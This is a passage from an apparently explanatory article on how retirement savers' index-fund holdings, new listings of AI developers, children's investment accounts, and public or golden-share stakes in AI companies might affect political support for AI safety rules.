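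Over other periods, the equal-weight saver came out ahead. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *More Equal Than Others* (2023) reports that the equal-weight index beat the standard one over its first 20 years. It also did better in October 2026, by 5.7 percentage points, worth about $13,700 on the near-retiree's US stocks. Anguiano (2025), in *Addressing Concentration with the S&P 500 3% Capped Index*, found that the capped index fell less than the standard index in four of the five worst declines of the past 25 years, though S&P had to calculate most of that record retroactively because the index is new. Both kinds of fund reduce a saver's dependence on the largest companies, but nobody can predict how much the saver will gain or lose by choosing them.

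Switching to an equal-weight fund may not work if many savers do it. Brendan McCann, a Morningstar analyst whom Estrada quotes, thinks trading could become harder for the largest equal-weight fund if it quadrupled to around $400 billion, because it has to invest as much in the smallest companies as in the largest. If $2 trillion of retirement money moved from the standard index to the equal-weight one, the funds would have to own $4 billion of every company, which would be a large part of the smallest ones. They would also sell about $760 billion of shares in the ten largest, which could push down the prices that savers were worried about. Opponents could then attack the pension reform in the same way as an AI rule.

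Changing only the default for new contributions would avoid a sudden sale but take decades to work. A capped index is easier to use on a large scale because it still gives big companies more weight than small ones. Savers have shown little interest in it so far. The iShares capped fund held only about $32 million on 1 December 2026, nearly 20 months after its launch.

### New listings and the index rules

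At the start of 2026, index funds held Alphabet and Meta, which develop their own AI models, but savers had a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic only indirectly, through partners and investors such as Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. OpenAI is likely to be next. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*), and its president made similar remarks in November (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

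Funds that track an index generally have to buy shares in any company that joins it, whatever the price. Several index providers changed their rules in 2026 so that very large new companies could join sooner.

| Index | How soon a very large new company can enter | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | Usually after 15 trading days | A market value among the top 40 in the index |
| Russell 1000 | About a week, in SpaceX's case | The provider's rules for early entry |
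| S&P Total Market Index | Five business days after the provider announces it | Enough shares available for trading |
| S&P 500 | After 12 months | A profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four combined, and at least 10% of shares available for trading |

S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered halving the S&P 500's waiting period and exempting the largest companies from the rules on profits and tradable shares. It rejected all three changes on 4 June. Investors have roughly $24 trillion tied to the index, according to Bloomberg's *S&P Weighs Rule Changes That Would Speed SpaceX S&P 500 Entry* (2026). *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion* (FitzGerald, 2026) concludes that S&P 500 funds can't own Anthropic before late 2027, and the company's losses could keep it out for longer. A private committee has delayed part of the growth in savers' exposure to AI stocks without a vote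 in Congress.

The delay does not protect everyone with a 401(k). Many target-date funds buy the whole US market instead of the S&P 500, so they may already own SpaceX and could soon own Anthropic. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that Anthropic will join that index on 21 December. Anthropic's shares had risen nearly 50% in six trading days, giving the company a market value of $1.58 trillion. Berenberg, a bank cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026), expected index funds to buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month.

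Parekh (2026), in *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*, compares index funds' forced buying of these shares to force-feeding geese for foie gras. The funds have to buy less than the companies' headline values suggest, because most of the shares are not yet available for trading. Under rules Nasdaq (2026) introduced in May, a company's weight in the Nasdaq-100 is based on no more than three times the value of its tradable shares. A $2 trillion company with 5% of its shares available would count as $300 billion. Quartz (2026) reports a figure of about $300 billion for SpaceX and a weight of roughly 1.3%. As founders, employees and early investors sell, the companies' weights will rise and index funds will have to buy more.

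If SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI all joined the S&P 500 at full value, savers' exposure to AI would rise only moderately. The three companies would make up about 6% of the index, or $14,400 of the near-retiree's US stocks. AI-related companies, broadly defined, would rise from 48% of the index to about 51%, because funds would pay for the new shares partly by selling other AI stocks.

The political effect could be larger, because safety rules for advanced AI fall most heavily on model developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when California passed its safety law, but a future rule could prompt a headline about Anthropic's share price within minutes. The loss to savers would still be small. At full weight in the S&P 500, Anthropic would account for about $5,300 of the near-retiree's account, and a one-third fall in its share price would cost $1,800, less than a fifth of what the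 account gains or loses in an ordinary month.

Listing also helps regulators. A listed company has to publish its accounts and warn investors about serious risks. Researchers can also use event studies to test the company's claims about what a rule would cost, which was impossible while its shares traded only privately.

### Private assets and children's accounts

In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Labor Department to clarify its guidance so that more 401(k) plans could offer private equity, cryptocurrency and other alternative assets. Private equity funds own companies with no listed shares. The law professors Sean Anderson and Robert Lawless argue in Bloomberg's *Crypto and Private Equity Won't Make Your 401(k) Great Again* (2025) that savers would pay higher fees for more volatile accounts. They also object to the order's aim of curbing lawsuits against employers, because fear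 of those lawsuits keeps risky investments out of the plans.

Supporters see private assets as a way to diversify, but the effect on AI exposure depends on what the funds buy. Suppose the near-retiree's target-date fund moved 10% of the account, or $67,000, into private assets, with a fifth of that money going to AI companies and data-centre loans. The fund would sell existing investments to make the move, reducing the amount in the ten largest companies from $96,500 to about $86,900. Adding the $13,400 in private AI assets would bring the total to about $100,300, only slightly more than before.

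But in a crash, savers would see losses on private assets late, because managers usually estimate the value of these assets only every few months, and savers might not connect the losses with a rule. This weakens the case that savers' anger deters regulation. Private assets are also hard to sell quickly, and a fund that stopped savers from withdrawing their money would create much more pressure for a rescue than a fall in an index fund would. The order therefore has the opposite effect from AI Now's proposal.

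Congress has also extended share ownership to children. Under the tax law of July 2025, the Treasury puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for each eligible American child born from 2025 to 2028. Families can add up to $5,000 a year. The money must go into funds that track the S&P 500 or another broad index of mainly US companies, and the child normally can't withdraw any before the year of their 18th birthday. The law also limits fund fees to 0.1% a year, which protects children's savings but rules out the largest equal-weight fund at its current fee.

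If the government opens 3.6 million accounts a year, about $1.4 billion of its money goes into the ten largest companies, a tiny sum compared with their combined value of about $28 trillion. A 30% fall in their shares would cost a newborn's account $120. However, the programme reaches many families who own no other stocks, and in the Israeli experiment as little as $50 in shares affected votes. Parents who add money every month might follow the market in a similar way, though those who never open the app probably won't.

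### Spreading shares to win votes

Governments have good political reasons to spread share ownership. Biais and Perotti (2002), in *Machiavellian Privatization*, use a mathematical model to show how selling state companies could help a right-wing government stay in power. In the model, middle-class voters would normally support an opposition party that promised to redistribute income. If they own enough shares, they lose more from the fall in share prices that redistribution would cause than they gain from the policy itself, so they vote for the government. A simplified version of the condition is:

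shares needed = voter's gain from the policy ÷ percentage fall in share prices

If redistribution would give a voter $1,000 and lower share prices by 20%, the voter needs more than $5,000 in shares to oppose it.

Voters may not buy enough shares at the market price, and the government usually can't legally offer them only to people whose votes it wants. Biais and Perotti propose selling shares to everyone below their value and rationing them so that middle-class buyers get enough. Greater inequality makes this more expensive, because middle-class voters have more to gain from redistribution, and the plan fails if society is unequal enough.

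It can also fail if voters expect one another not to buy shares. Each will then expect the opposition to win and the shares to fall, so nobody buys. *Machiavellian Underpricing*, an earlier version of Biais and Perotti's paper, points out that the government can prevent this by giving shares away, either directly or through investment and pension funds.

Default 401(k) funds and Trump Accounts spread shares in much the same way, whether or not anyone intended the political effect. But the condition shows why this might not block ordinary AI rules. A 60-year-old with the median account of $106,000 has about $15,300 in the ten largest companies. A rule that lowered those companies' value by 0.5% would cost this saver about $70, so even a small benefit from the rule would outweigh the loss. A 28% drop would cost $4,300. The model also assumes that voters know what they own and can work out how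 each party's policies would affect it, but few people in a default fund do.

Britain's experience shows that wide share ownership does not guarantee an industry political protection. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government sold shares in British Telecom, British Gas and other state companies to millions of people. Labour still won the 1997 election by a landslide after promising a windfall tax on the privatised utilities, and the tax raised about £5 billion. Many of the original buyers had sold their shares by then, and those who hadn't usually owned only a few.

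### Public stakes and public control

Giving the public a share of AI companies could create the same kind of dependence. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed taxing large American companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and giving every adult part of the proceeds. More recent proposals include the 5% government stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed in July 2026 and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for 50%.

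At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake in OpenAI is worth about $160 per American adult, and a 50% stake about $1,600. If a rule cut the company's value by 28%, each adult would lose about $45 with the smaller stake or $450 with the larger one. A $45 loss is unlikely to worry many people, but they could care more about a regular payment than its size suggests. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half in 2016 and became deeply unpopular, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising larger dividends.

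Alaska's fund invests around the world, so Alaskans don't depend on the share price of any one oil company. A public AI fund could do the same by gradually selling the shares it received and buying a broad mix of other investments. People would then have less reason to oppose AI rules, though the government would give up the shares' voting rights.

Those votes are the main argument on the other side. A 401(k) saver bears an AI company's losses without any say in how it is run. A government with half the shares could appoint directors and require safety tests without passing a law, and the public would receive half of any dividends. Norway's government owns 67% of the oil company Equinor and still taxes profits from oil production at 78%. But it also keeps offering companies new areas to explore for oil. Public ownership has not made the state eager to shrink the industry, so a public stake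 in AI companies may not lead to a slowdown either.

A government can also control a company without owning much of it. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) describes how states that sold companies often kept special powers, such as a veto over takeovers. In 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" of this kind in U.S. Steel, which lets it block certain plant closures and a move of the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government stop the release of a dangerous model without giving the Treasury or voters a financial reason to keep the share price high. It would also give the president a power over one company that courts and Congress might find hard to check.
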